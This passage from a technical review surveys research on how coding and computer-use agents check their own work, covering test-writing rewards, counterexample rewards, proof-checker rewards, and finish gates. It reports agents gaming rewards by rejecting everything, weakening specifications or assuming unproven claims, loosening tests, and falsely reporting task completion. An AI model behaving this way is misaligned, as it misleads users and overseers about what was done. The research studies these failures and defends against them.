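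| The same, with the detection score added | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Full method, with assertion credit | 43.0% | 41.7% |

The last three rows start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same training issues and the same numbers of updates and attempts, which allows a comparison that the studies of outcome rewards lacked. The model trained on correctness alone solved more issues, but its precision rose by only 1.7 points, compared with 14.9 for the full method.

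Correctness-only training looks somewhat better when measured by the share of wrong repairs in a fixed collection that the agent's tests rejected. That share was 73.0% for the fine-tuned agent, 78.0% after correctness-only training, and 87.4% with the full method. An outcome reward can therefore improve the tests' ability to distinguish wrong repairs from correct ones, but much less than a reward that measures this ability directly.

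The evidence that better tests produce more correct repairs is weaker. The full method solved 3.4 points more than correctness-only training, which is about nine issues out of 270. A separate experiment supports the connection by combining the untrained and trained models in different roles:

| Model that writes repairs | Model that tests them | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 31.9% |
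| Untrained | Trained | 36.5% |
| Trained | Untrained | 38.5% |
| Trained | Trained | 43.0% |

The trained tester helped by about the same amount whichever model wrote the repairs. It also helped when the agent chose among eight candidate patches. Fine-tuning followed by the full method raised the share of issues with at least one correct candidate from 46.7% to 60.7%, and the share where the agent chose a correct one from 33.5% to 50.5%.

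After reinforcement learning, the median test contained 11 assertions, up from none, even though its length fell from 42 lines to 33.

Running tests on wrong programs seems to be the essential part. When Mohsin and colleagues removed the mutants and rewarded only self-consistency, the agent solved 38.1% of issues, slightly fewer than with correctness-only training, and its precision was 29.5%. When they assigned credit to assertions at random, precision was 31.5%, so it matters which assertions receive credit.

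The faults must also be hard enough. With only simple, rule-based mutants, the agent's tests caught every mutant for every training issue, but only 66% of new mutants made after the tests were final. Adding mutants from Claude raised the share of new mutants caught to 85%, although the tests then caught every mutant for only 88% of training issues.

Better tests can also come at the expense of better repairs. When Mohsin and colleagues gave correctness less weight, precision rose to 43.2% but the share of issues solved fell to 38.9%.

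### Why precision can be low when rejection is high

The tests reject 87.4% of wrong repairs, but their precision is only 41.7% because most of the candidate repairs were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the published acceptance rates and precision imply that only about 10% to 12% of the candidates were correct.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate patches are correct. The tests accept 80% of the correct patches, or 80, and 12.6% of the 900 wrong ones, or about 113. Precision is therefore about 41%, since 80 of the 193 accepted patches are correct. If 40% of the candidates had been correct, as in the earlier examples, precision would have been about 81%.

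The trained agent solves 43% of issues on its first attempt, so the second mix is closer to what it faces when it tests its own work. But 81% is probably too optimistic, because the fixed collection contains repairs from other generators, while an agent's own wrong patch may come from the same misreading as its test.

### Unfamiliar errors and unfamiliar projects

The tests also became less effective as the wrong programs became less like those used in training.

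| Source of wrong programs | Rejected after fine-tuning | Rejected after the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of mutant | 80% | 91% |
| Kinds of mutant withheld from training | 73% | 84% |
| Mutants from a model not used in training | 68% | 79% |
| Natural errors by other repair systems | 62% | 74% |

The last row matters most in practice because its errors are natural rather than planted. Training raised the rejection rate for these errors by 12 points, but the tests still accepted about a quarter of the wrong repairs. Mohsin and colleagues also describe the wrong repairs behind the 87.4% figure as natural errors, and do not explain why that rate is higher. If 40% of repairs are correct, and the tests reject 74% of wrong repairs and accept 78% of correct ones, a pass would raise confidence in a repair to 67% rather than 81%.

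Complete detection remained rare. On only 15.6% of the held-out issues did the agent's test catch every mutant, compared with 2.8% before reinforcement learning.

Assertion credit may also encourage overly strict tests, because an assertion loses no credit for rejecting correct work. In a variant that did reduce credit for this, the tests accepted 84% of correct alternative repairs instead of 78%, and the share of issues solved was almost unchanged at 43.3%. Mohsin and colleagues did not use this variant for their main results.

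The agent did not train on the 270 held-out issues, but all of them had appeared in the earlier diagnostic study of 500 issues that motivated the method. The researchers had therefore already seen how agents failed on them and could have designed the method around those failures. On the 90 issues from projects absent from training, reinforcement learning raised the share solved from 32.2% to 40.0%, about the same gain as on the other issues. Memorisation of the training projects is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, although these 90 issues were also in the diagnostic study.

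Other benchmarks provide a more independent test:

| Benchmark | Solved after fine-tuning | Solved after the full method | Precision, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-PolyBench | 24.2% | 31.8% | 17.5%, 26.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 15.7% | 20.2% | 21.0%, 24.7% |
| DeepSWE | 0% | 0% | 23.1%, 38.6% |

DeepSWE uses a looser definition of a correct patch when measuring precision, so its value in the last column is not comparable with the others. The agent did not completely solve any DeepSWE tasks, which suggests that better checking does little when an agent cannot produce a correct repair. On SWE-bench Pro, precision improved by less than four points.

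### Paying for an input that breaks the program

A reward can also require the agent to demonstrate one specific failure in the solution it is checking. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model, ARBITER, to judge solutions to programming-contest problems. ARBITER reads the problem and a candidate program, runs its own experiments, and decides whether the program is correct. If it suspects a fault, it explains the fault and submits a short script that generates an input meant to expose it.

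The training software then checks whether the input is legal and compares the program's output with that of a reference solution. For a faulty program, ARBITER earns:

| Result | Reward added |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict that the program is faulty | 0.05 |
| The script runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The input makes the program fail | 0.75 |
| Correct type of failure | 0.05 |

Suppose `average` were a contest problem and the candidate were the patch for `None`. Submitting `[2, 4]` would earn at most 0.20, because the program handles it correctly. Submitting `None` would earn 0.10 if the problem allowed only lists. Submitting the empty list would earn the full 1.00 if ARBITER also identified the failure as a runtime error.

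Deng and colleagues chose this reward after a simpler one failed. In a trial run, they rewarded the model only for reaching the right verdict. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could score well by calling every program faulty. The training reward rose, but accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56% and 58%. Under this simpler reward, the model learned to skip the check, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to less than one.

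The final reward still treats the two verdicts differently, because a single input can prove a program wrong but not right. ARBITER therefore earns 1.00 for correctly accepting a program, with no evidence required. Suppose it estimates that a program has a 40% chance of being correct and that, if the program is faulty, it has a 40% chance of finding an input that breaks it. Accepting the program earns 0.40 on average, while rejecting it with a legal input earns about 0.31, assuming no reward for wrongly rejecting a correct program. In this case, the reward favours accepting a program that is probably faulty.

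Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward each time ARBITER accepted an incorrect program. On harder contest problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that ARBITER accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version. An agent deciding whether to report success may need a different balance, because it stops working once it accepts an incorrect solution.

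With the same tools available before and after, training raised the accuracy of ARBITER's verdicts on a benchmark of 900 programs from 71.4% to 87.4%. The share of faulty programs it could break rose from 40.6% to 62.7% across that benchmark and another containing only faulty programs.

Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of ARBITER's explanations to find out whether its successful counterexamples came from correctly identifying what was wrong with the programs. Among reports with a counterexample for a program that compiled, the input broke the program 71.6% of the time when the explanation was correct and 10.3% of the time when it was wrong or too vague to use. When other models revised their programs using ARBITER's feedback, the verdict and explanation usually helped more than the verdict and input script.

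Checking for longer did not always improve the results, because long attempts ran out of time. Deng and colleagues penalised an attempt's length only when it was unusually long and earned nearly full reward, and at least a quarter of its group shared the top reward. This spared failed attempts and rare successes, where more work might be worthwhile. In a trial with the penalty always on, the success rate for breaking programs eventually fell from 62.3% to 59.1%, so they switched the penalty on and off during training.

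ARBITER's evidence could also override the official test results. One contest program used 0 to mean that nobody had set a minimum, although 0 was also a legal minimum. The program had passed every official test, but ARBITER found a three-line input that made it fail. The reward includes an extra 0.10 for such discoveries. Mohsin and colleagues' method would count the same discovery as a false rejection, because it treats the grading test results as final.

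That difference depends on the setting. Contest problems define which inputs are legal and have reference solutions that give the right output. A GitHub issue usually has neither, so a developer would have to supply both before using ARBITER's reward for ordinary bug repair.

### Rewards from proof checkers

A *program verifier* tries to prove that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. A specification for `average` could require it to return 0 for an empty list. Given the patch for `None`, the verifier would report a possible division by zero, even if nobody had thought to test `[]`.

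*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with two such verifiers: Dafny, which has its own programming language, and Nagini, which checks Python. Each verifier breaks the specification into smaller claims, called *proof obligations*, and reports which ones it could not prove. The agent often has to help by adding annotations, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats.

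So that the agent can still learn when all its attempts fail, Ma and colleagues give partial credit for the weighted share of obligations proved, Ω, and adjust it as follows:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | Ω + 2, between 2 and 3 |
| Honest partial proof | Ω, between 0 and 1 |
| Specification changed, but nothing assumed without proof | Ω − 1, between −1 and 0 |
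| Claim assumed without proof | −2 or less |

The last two rows cover ways to get a verifier's approval without doing the work. An agent could weaken the specification until it required almost nothing, or tell the verifier to assume the claim it was supposed to prove. A separate audit checks for both. Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on the Dafny tasks failed the audit, depending on the model. By the end of training, almost none of the largest model's submissions failed.

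An annotation can also be true but useless, like a perfunctory test. For example, the loop annotation `invariant true` always holds but helps prove nothing. To detect such annotations, Ma and colleagues use *hidden probes*. They take annotations from a known proof, withhold them from the agent, and insert them into its program as claims to check. The agent earns credit only if its own annotations are strong enough to prove those claims. Before training, they drop any probe that the verifier can prove without annotations, as a developer would discard a test that passes on the original code.

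The main results for the largest model come from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs:

| Training | Adding annotations to a correct program | Writing the program and annotations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Reward only for a complete proof | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made a large difference when the agent also had to write the program. But those tasks have no hidden probes, because the agent's program may differ from the one in the known proof. Only the first kind of task has probes, and the difference there was 1.5 points, or two of 129 problems. The experiment therefore supports partial credit but gives little evidence about whether the probes helped. Ma and colleagues also used the same held-out problems to choose each run's best checkpoint, so the absolute rates are probably somewhat too high.

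A proof covers every input, unlike Mohsin and colleagues' mutants or ARBITER's counterexamples. But someone has to write the specification, and a proof against a misread specification would be no more useful than the test on `None`. The proof may also be about something other than the submitted code. In another experiment, agents had to repair a real Python project and prove the required behaviour in a separate Nagini program. With help from a model trained to write proofs, the share of attempts with a complete proof rose from 76.1% to 88.1%, and the share with a patch that passed the project's withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Some agents therefore proved their Nagini program correct but submitted a patch that failed those tests.

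## Separating the agent that tests from the agent that repairs

If one agent writes both a patch and its test, the same misreading of the issue can affect both. The agent can also loosen a test that its patch fails. Tao and colleagues' system, ExecCritic, uses separate agents for testing and repair. Neither agent sees the other's reasoning, and the repair agent cannot edit the test.

### How ExecCritic works

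1. The Test agent reads the issue and explores the original code. It submits a test, the exact command that runs it, and a short statement of the behaviour it checks, including other readings of the issue that it rejected.
2. The scaffold runs the test on a clean copy of the original code. The test must fail because of the program's behaviour, not because of a missing package or a timeout. The Test agent gets up to five attempts.
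3. The scaffold freezes the first test that qualifies.
4. The Repair agent writes a patch from the same issue, and the scaffold runs the frozen test on it.
5. If the test fails, the Repair agent sees the output but not the test's code. It can revise the patch up to five times, with 40 turns for each revision, or submit it anyway if it thinks the test is wrong.
6. If the test passes, the scaffold submits the patch at once. If the fifth revision still fails, the scaffold submits that one.

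When none of the Test agent's attempts qualifies, the Repair agent's first patch goes forward unrevised.

One of the published cases resembles the invented bug. A Django task required an error when an argument called `real_apps` had the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if the argument counted as true in Python, so it didn't check an empty list. The frozen test failed because an empty list raised no error. The Repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the test passed.

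### The Test agent's reward

During training, the scaffold also runs each test on the developers' repair to see whether it achieves Base-to-Gold success, failing on the original code and passing on the repair. The scaffold then tries the test on up to eight other patches, which the grading tests have already labelled correct or wrong, and calculates its *balanced accuracy*:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct patches accepted}}{\text{correct patches}} + \frac{\text{wrong patches rejected}}{\text{wrong patches}}\right)$$

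The Test agent never sees these results, which only determine its reward:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid submission | −0.2 |
| Passes on the original code or fails on the developers' repair | 0 |
| Base-to-Gold success, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Base-to-Gold success, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Base-to-Gold success, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

A test in one of the last three rows earns half as much if the agent's attempt was more than eight turns longer than the shortest attempt in that row.

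Suppose there are eight labelled patches for the `average([])` bug. Three are correct, including one that returns `0.0`. Of the five wrong ones, two still raise an error and three return 1.

| Test | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Balanced accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `average([]) == 0` | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| `str(average([])) == "0"` | 2 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
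| `average([])` with no assertion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| `average([2, 4]) == 3` | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last test gets no reward because it passes on the original code. Averaging the two rates prevents the more common kind of patch from dominating the score. If seven of the eight patches were wrong, a test that rejected everything would be right 87.5% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. That test would get no reward in any case, because it would also reject the developers' repair.

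Training cannot favour a rigorous test over a lax one on issues where all the labelled patches are wrong. The formula counts the half of the score that depends on correct patches as zero, so even a perfect test scores 0.5 and receives a reward of 0.2.

### The Repair agent's reward

The Repair agent trains separately. Its feedback comes from one of the official fail-to-pass tests, with the code hidden, and its reward depends on both that test and the full grading suite:

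| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Missing or invalid patch, or an edited test | 0 |
| Fails the selected test | 0.1 |
| Passes the selected test but fails the full suite | 0.2 |
| Passes both after a revision | 1.0 |
| Passes both on the first attempt | 1.5 |

The extra 0.5 discourages the agent from submitting a careless first patch and waiting for feedback. With it, the trained agent solved 68.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt and 72.6% after revision, compared with 66.4% and 71.4% without it.

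Training with generated tests instead of official ones gave a slightly lower final rate, 70.9%. A correct patch that fails a faulty test receives a reward of only 0.1, so the agent learns to satisfy the test even when the test is wrong.

### Good tests help and bad tests hurt

Both agents use Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. Tao and colleagues held the Repair agent fixed and changed only the source of its tests. The last two columns show the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

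| Source of tests | Base-to-Gold success | Untrained Repair agent | Trained Repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate test | none | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Test agent | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Test agent | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| One official fail-to-pass test | all, by definition | 69.4% | 77.6% |

With the untrained Repair agent, tests from the untrained Test agent reduced the number of tasks solved by about 20 out of 500, while tests from GPT-5.6 Sol increased it by about 20. Separating the roles therefore made the system worse unless the tests were good enough. Even in the first row, the Repair agent could run any tests it liked before submitting its first patch, so that row does not show performance without checking.

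The drop to 57.3% probably came from the revisions. The scaffold submits a first patch unchanged if it passes, so a faulty test lowers the success rate only when the agent breaks a correct patch while trying to pass the test. The trained Repair agent's success rate fell almost as much, by 3.7 points. It could have submitted its patch despite the failure, but its training gave it no reason to doubt a test. The feedback during training came from official tests, so a failure always meant that the patch would fail the grading suite.

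GPT-5.6 Sol also improved when it did both the testing and the repair, from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, its score rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although feedback from official tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that a test aimed at one behaviour misses too much of a larger task. The median task has three fail-to-pass tests on SWE-bench Pro and one on SWE-bench Verified.

Each solved rate is an average over three repair runs, but each Test agent wrote its tests only once, so the rates don't show how much the results would vary with a new set of tests.

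### What training added

Imitating 5,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised the Test agent's Base-to-Gold success from 22.2% to 39.6%. Doubling the number of examples brought no further gain, but reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 62.2%. Imitation seems to have been a necessary first step, since the reward stayed low when reinforcement learning started from the untrained model.

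The training data was all in Python, and the skill carried over unevenly to other languages. Base-to-Gold success was 66.7% on Rust tasks and 58.3% on C++, but only 26.1% on C and 2.4% on Java.

Together, the trained Test and Repair agents solved 72.6% of tasks, while the trained Repair agent alone solved 68.3%. Tao and colleagues state that they did not match the two conditions for compute. The revisions were short, averaging 13 turns across the 120 attempts that needed them. But the Test agent works on every task, for up to 60 turns, and it made 40 model calls in each of two cases described in detail. A Repair agent given the same extra compute might have gained some of the 4.3 points alone, for instance by making a second attempt.

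### What separation does not fix

The two agents start from the same model and read the same issue, so they can misread it in the same way. The test `average(None) == 0` would qualify because it fails on the original code, and the scaffold would then submit the patch that handles `None`.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, distinguish two ways a test can be independent of a patch. Withholding the test until the patch is final keeps it from influencing the repair, but if the same model wrote both, the test may still depend on the same interpretation as the patch. They recommend recording the two kinds of independence separately instead of calling a check "independent".

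Tao and colleagues do not report how often their agents' errors coincide. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* reports this for a single agent that writes both the patch and the test. On 433 tasks, both were wrong 86 times, 1.87 times as often as expected if the errors were independent. Some of that overlap must come from difficult issues, which would also make two separate agents fail together.

A pass also ends the episode, even if the test is poor. If the test has no assertion, a patch that returns 1 for an empty list passes, and the Repair agent cannot look further. The agent can overrule a failure it considers mistaken, but not a pass. A lax test may therefore do more damage here than in an ordinary session, where the agent can keep checking after a pass.

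### Letting the test and the repair change together

Freezing the test keeps the Repair agent from weakening it, but it also keeps anyone from correcting it. CoHarden, the method in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (July 2026), lets one agent revise both. After writing its first test, with no source edits allowed, the agent goes through up to five rounds:

1. The agent produces a patch and a revised test that fails without the patch and passes with it.
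2. A language model writes up to 12 wrong variants of the patch. They hide the symptom, fix only part of the bug, special-case the tested input, or substitute a similar but incorrect operation.
3. The scaffold runs the new test and the previous one on every variant, and counts those that the new test accepts and the previous one rejected.
4. If these make up more than 20% of the variants, the test has become too lax. The scaffold restores the agent's first test, keeps the patch, and shows the agent which variants got through.
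5. If the test has changed and the share is 20% or less, the loop ends.

About three quarters of the tasks needed only one round of variants. With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden solved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 61.4% when the same agent wrote a patch and a test together. Extra rounds alone do not explain the gain, because an agent given five rounds but only general advice to review and improve its work solved 63.8%, and its tests became less reliable. CoHarden also raised the success rate from 70.0% to 76.2% with GPT-5.4 and from 70.8% to 78.7% with Claude Opus 4.5.

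These gains required no training, but they cost about 50% more per task with GPT-5-mini ($0.84 instead of $0.56). The method can still miss a shared misreading, because it compares each test only with the one before it. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* offers a related explanation for why the gains level off after about three rounds: the test increasingly checks for what the patch already does, while the patch adapts to what the test accepts.

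### Training one model for both jobs

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, which trains a single model to write both programs and tests for short programming problems. The model writes its tests from the problem description, without seeing any of the programs. For each problem, it produces 16 programs and 16 tests, and the training software runs every program against every test. The software also runs the programs against a set of known good tests to determine which programs are correct.

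A program earns more for each good test it passes. A test's reward depends on how it treats both kinds of program:

$$r = \begin{cases} \text{wrong programs rejected} & \text{if it accepts every correct program} \\ -\,\text{wrong programs accepted} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that accepts all six and rejects seven of the ten wrong ones earns 7. One that rejects a correct program and accepts four wrong ones earns −4. A test that accepts everything or rejects everything earns 0.

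Wang and colleagues derive this reward from a condition for when additional tests help to choose the best program. Let *p* be the share of tests that are correct, *a* the share of wrong programs that a correct test accepts, and *b* the share that an incorrect test accepts. Choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes more reliable as tests are added only if

$$p(1-a) - (1-p)\,b > 0$$

With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.5, the left side is 0.38 when 80% of the tests are correct and −0.23 when 25% are. In the second case, more tests make the choice worse. The derivation assumes that errors in the tests are independent, so it does not cover a misreading that affects all of them.

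Across five benchmarks and two model sizes, training raised the share of correct tests by an average of 37.8 points and the share of correct programs by 5.3 points. When the model chose among 16 of its own programs using 16 of its own tests, accuracy rose by 9.0 points. Training only the programming role did not make the tests more accurate. However, the benchmark problems are much simpler than repository repair, and each test is just an input and its expected output.

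*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan et al., 2026) argues against using one model to both write and test programs. If the model can see its own program, it can write trivial tests that the program is sure to pass. Hiding the program prevents this, but the tests then cannot target its weaknesses. Code-A1 therefore trains two models with opposing rewards, one for passing tests and the other for writing valid tests that the program fails. It did better than a single-model baseline at all three sizes tested, though it had twice as many parameters to train. The objection to using one model applies mainly when a program earns rewards for passing the model's own tests. In CURE, only the known good tests determine a program's reward, so trivial tests would not raise it.

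### Whether a single agent could do as well

"Separate" can refer to the model, the session in which it writes the test, or permission to change the test later. The three systems combine these differently:

| System | Models | Does the test writer see the patch? | Can the test change during repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecCritic | Two, trained from the same starting model | No | No |
| CoHarden | One | Not for the first test, but afterwards | Yes |
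| CURE | One | No | No repair stage |

One model seems able to fill both roles without serious difficulty. CURE improved both skills in the same model, as did Mohsin and colleagues' training on real repositories. CoHarden also gained eight points with one agent, although its scaffold controlled when the agent could edit code and supplied the wrong variants. A single agent can therefore gain at least some of the benefit. It is unclear whether it can gain all of it, since CoHarden's 69.4% and ExecCritic's 72.6% come from different models and task sets.

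A direct comparison would require training one model in both roles, then comparing its performance in two separate sessions with its performance in a single session, using the same computing budget. Tao and colleagues did not try this, but they consider a shared model desirable because it would need only one checkpoint and could transfer knowledge between the roles. They also warn that if both roles train together, each may adapt to the other instead of to the task. For example, the Test role might learn to write tests that the Repair role can easily pass, unless the reward still depends on the developers' repair and the grading tests.

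## Checking the final state in computer-use tasks

A coding agent can usually run what it has built, but a computer-use agent can often check its work only through screenshots. A settings window can close without applying the new setting. A document can show an edit that the agent never saved. The last screenshot may show the wrong page, such as the settings for another account.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, describe a screenshot as an incomplete view of the *program state*, the files, databases and other stored data behind the screen. If *s* is the state and *f*(*s*) the screenshot it produces, two different states can give

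$$f(s_1) = f(s_2)$$

A spreadsheet cell showing 1,240 may contain a formula or a typed number. If the user asked for a formula, the typed number is wrong, but a judge that receives only the screenshot has to give both the same verdict. A better vision model would not help, because the difference is not in the image. The agent has to select the cell to display its contents, or read the file.

For some tasks, the screen is the right evidence. For example, an agent that has to fix overlapping labels on a chart needs to look at the chart to check its work.

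### One spreadsheet task, from the cell to the file

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a formula in cell B7 of `sales.xlsx` that totals B2 to B6, and to save the file. The agent types something, and 1,240, the correct total, appears under the column. The work could still be wrong in several ways:

| Fault | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|
| B7 contains the typed number 1240 | Select B7 and read the formula bar |
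| The formula stops at B5, and B6 happens to be 0 | Read the range in the formula |
| The total is in B7 of the wrong sheet | Read the name on the sheet's tab |
| The agent never saved the workbook | Read the file from disk |
| A window asking about the file format is blocking the save | Take a new screenshot after saving, then read the file |
| The agent saved a copy under another name | Open `sales.xlsx` in the folder the user named |

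The formula bar gives a substantive check for the first fault but a perfunctory one for the fourth, since it looks the same before and after saving. A short script can check most of the list by reading the file:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

formula = load_workbook("sales.xlsx")["Sheet1"]["B7"].value
result = load_workbook("sales.xlsx", data_only=True)["Sheet1"]["B7"].value
print(formula, result)
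```

The output for a correct file should be `=SUM(B2:B6) 1240`. The first value is the formula, and the second is the result that the spreadsheet program stored when it last saved the file. The `openpyxl` library does not calculate formulas, so if the agent had used it to write the formula, the second value would be `None` until a spreadsheet program opened and saved the file.

Requiring that exact formula would be too strict, because `=B2+B3+B4+B5+B6` is also correct. A better test is to change B2 in a copy of the file, recalculate, and confirm that the total changes by the same amount.

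Some research systems already cover these faults in their judges' instructions. *EchoPath* (2026) instructs a model not to accept an edit just because the requested text is visible, and to look for signs of unsaved changes. The judge in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) counts a missing save as a failure only if the task instructions include saving.

### Selections that never take effect

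Many web pages also separate choosing a value from applying it. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 short tasks, each about one part of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider. In one task, the page has three similar tables, and the agent has to filter the Invoices table to late payments in euros. It must choose "Late" and "EUR", then click that table's own Apply button, because the selection is only a draft until then. The benchmark counts a task as complete only when the page is in the required *committed state*, which here means the filter has taken effect.

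Guan and colleagues used two methods to sort failed runs by cause. A program labelled runs from five models, starting from the usual problem with each component and adjusting for what the agent did. GPT-5.4 classified one model's failures from their logs and screenshots.

| Cause of failure | Five models, 8,864 failed runs | One model, 2,752 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Did not apply or confirm the change | 11.6% | 20.0% |
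| Lost an open menu, editor or selection before applying it | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Acted on the wrong item | 11.2% | 31.6% |

The columns cover different models and use different labelling rules, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Another model reviewed 20 selected cases and changed the label on five. Still, missing confirmations were common under both methods, even though a person needs only 2.7 steps on average to finish one of these tasks.

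The pages show a success banner as soon as the state is right, which real websites do not do. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents reach the committed state, but gives little evidence of how often they would wrongly report success. Such false reports could arise when an agent misreads the page. In one case, an agent had to reorder a column of cards to match a reference panel, but it misread the panel and concluded that the cards already matched. It spent all 20 steps repeating that the task was complete and never moved a card.

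### Finished on the screen, missing from the disk

Longer desktop tasks give an agent more chances to miss a step. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 applications. Some agents could use only the screen, while others used commands written for each application. After each run, a program inspected the resulting files and application data. The best screen-only agent, running on GPT-5.4, passed every check on 59.1% of tasks.

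Zhou and colleagues read 80 of that agent's failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 61.3%, the agent made a mistake in the sequence of steps, such as missing a confirmation or stopping early. In the other 38.7%, it could not find or use the right control. They also describe a "self-checking and verification gap", where an agent declares success without confirming that the required file or change exists. They give no percentage for this gap because they counted each such run under whichever of the two causes accompanied it.

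In one of these runs, the agent had to add three labels to a recording in Audacity, an audio editor, save the project, and export the labels to a text file. It created the labels correctly, used an export window and stopped, but the text file did not exist. The agent would have found the problem if it had looked for the file in one of Audacity's file windows.

Telling the agent how to do the work barely raised its pass rate. Zhou and colleagues rewrote 176 tasks to include the menu paths and the steps for saving or exporting. The average run became 21% faster, but the pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task. The added instructions did not cover how to check the result, so the experiment does not show whether asking the agent to check its work would have helped more.

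*Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, describes a similar failure in Word, where the agent chose PDF as the export format but never clicked the final Save button. Users who cannot see the screen depend even more on an accurate report.

An agent can report success on most of the tasks it fails. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examined all 125 tasks that a multi-agent system failed. In 111 of them (89%), the system reported success although the final state was wrong. In the other 14, it gave up or ran out of budget.

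### Having the evidence and using it

An agent may make a false report because it lacks evidence or because it fails to use the evidence it has. The desktop studies do not separate these causes well. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test, although its agents operate robots through software instead of using a desktop.

In one experiment, Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, attempted 30 tasks with simulated robot arms, such as setting up dominoes or inserting a graphics card. The agents controlled the arms through tool calls or short Python programs and received camera images after each reply that moved an arm. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up or reached a limit. A scoring program then evaluated the result from the objects' recorded positions, without showing the agent its evaluation.

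| Result | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed runs that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims that a fresh judge recognised | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| False claims made without looking again | 69.7% | 92.1% |

The fresh judge was GPT-6 Astra in a new session. It received the instruction, any hint that came with the task, and the last images the agent had received before making its claim. In most cases, then, the agent already had images that showed the failure. Codex ran on the same model as the judge, so a difference in ability to read images cannot explain its result, though it might explain part of Claude Code's.

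In one run, Codex had to stand dominoes in a chain leading to a bell. It mentioned in its final message that a blue domino had fallen, but still declared the task complete. The judge concluded from the images alone that the fallen domino had broken the chain.

Another image would probably not have helped there. Unlike the agent, the judge only had to decide whether the task was complete, and it had no earlier actions of its own to justify or recall incorrectly. Bai and colleagues did not test the effects of these differences separately. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that agents in simulated rooms sometimes reported success after making no progress. It suggests that they may have misjudged the room or used the report as a default way to stop.

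The judge's figures come from 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out one task that neither agent solved. They also left out six whose outcome was hard to see in a final image, because the judge rejected many correct completions of those tasks. On the remaining tasks, the judge confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's. If the judge's rates held for all 30 tasks, accepting only claims the judge confirmed would cut the share that are false from 26% to about 10% for Claude Code and from 22% to about 5% for Codex. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the omitted tasks are harder to judge.

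Checking each action separately helped much less. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object correctly, and ran 60 episodes under each condition. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Condition | Failed runs | Failed runs that ended in a completion claim |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Report failed actions | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
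| Report and retry failed actions | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The percentage fell, but the number of false claims hardly changed. An agent can complete every click in a spreadsheet and still save the wrong file.

### A gate that never reads the agent's report

In StateAct, a system built by Yang and colleagues, the main agent works mostly through code and has a second agent do any work that needs the screen. When the main agent tries to finish, the scaffold starts a separate check of the whole task, called the *finish gate*.

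The gate receives the user's exact instruction and access to the machine, where it can run commands, read files and query web pages. It does not receive the expected answer or the main agent's messages, plan and reasons for finishing. It must find the file or application data that the user asked the agent to change, and reject evidence that exists only in a separate file the agent created. If it finds a fault, the main agent goes back to work, for up to three rounds.

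In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar's own data contained only 8, so the gate rejected the work. The gate also never reads claims of success like the one that misled the learned verifier in *R2E-Gym*.

Yang and colleagues tested StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks. They compared the gate's last verdict on each task with the benchmark's own grading:

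| Last verdict | Fully correct tasks | Imperfect tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |
| Agent never tried to finish | 0 | 3 |

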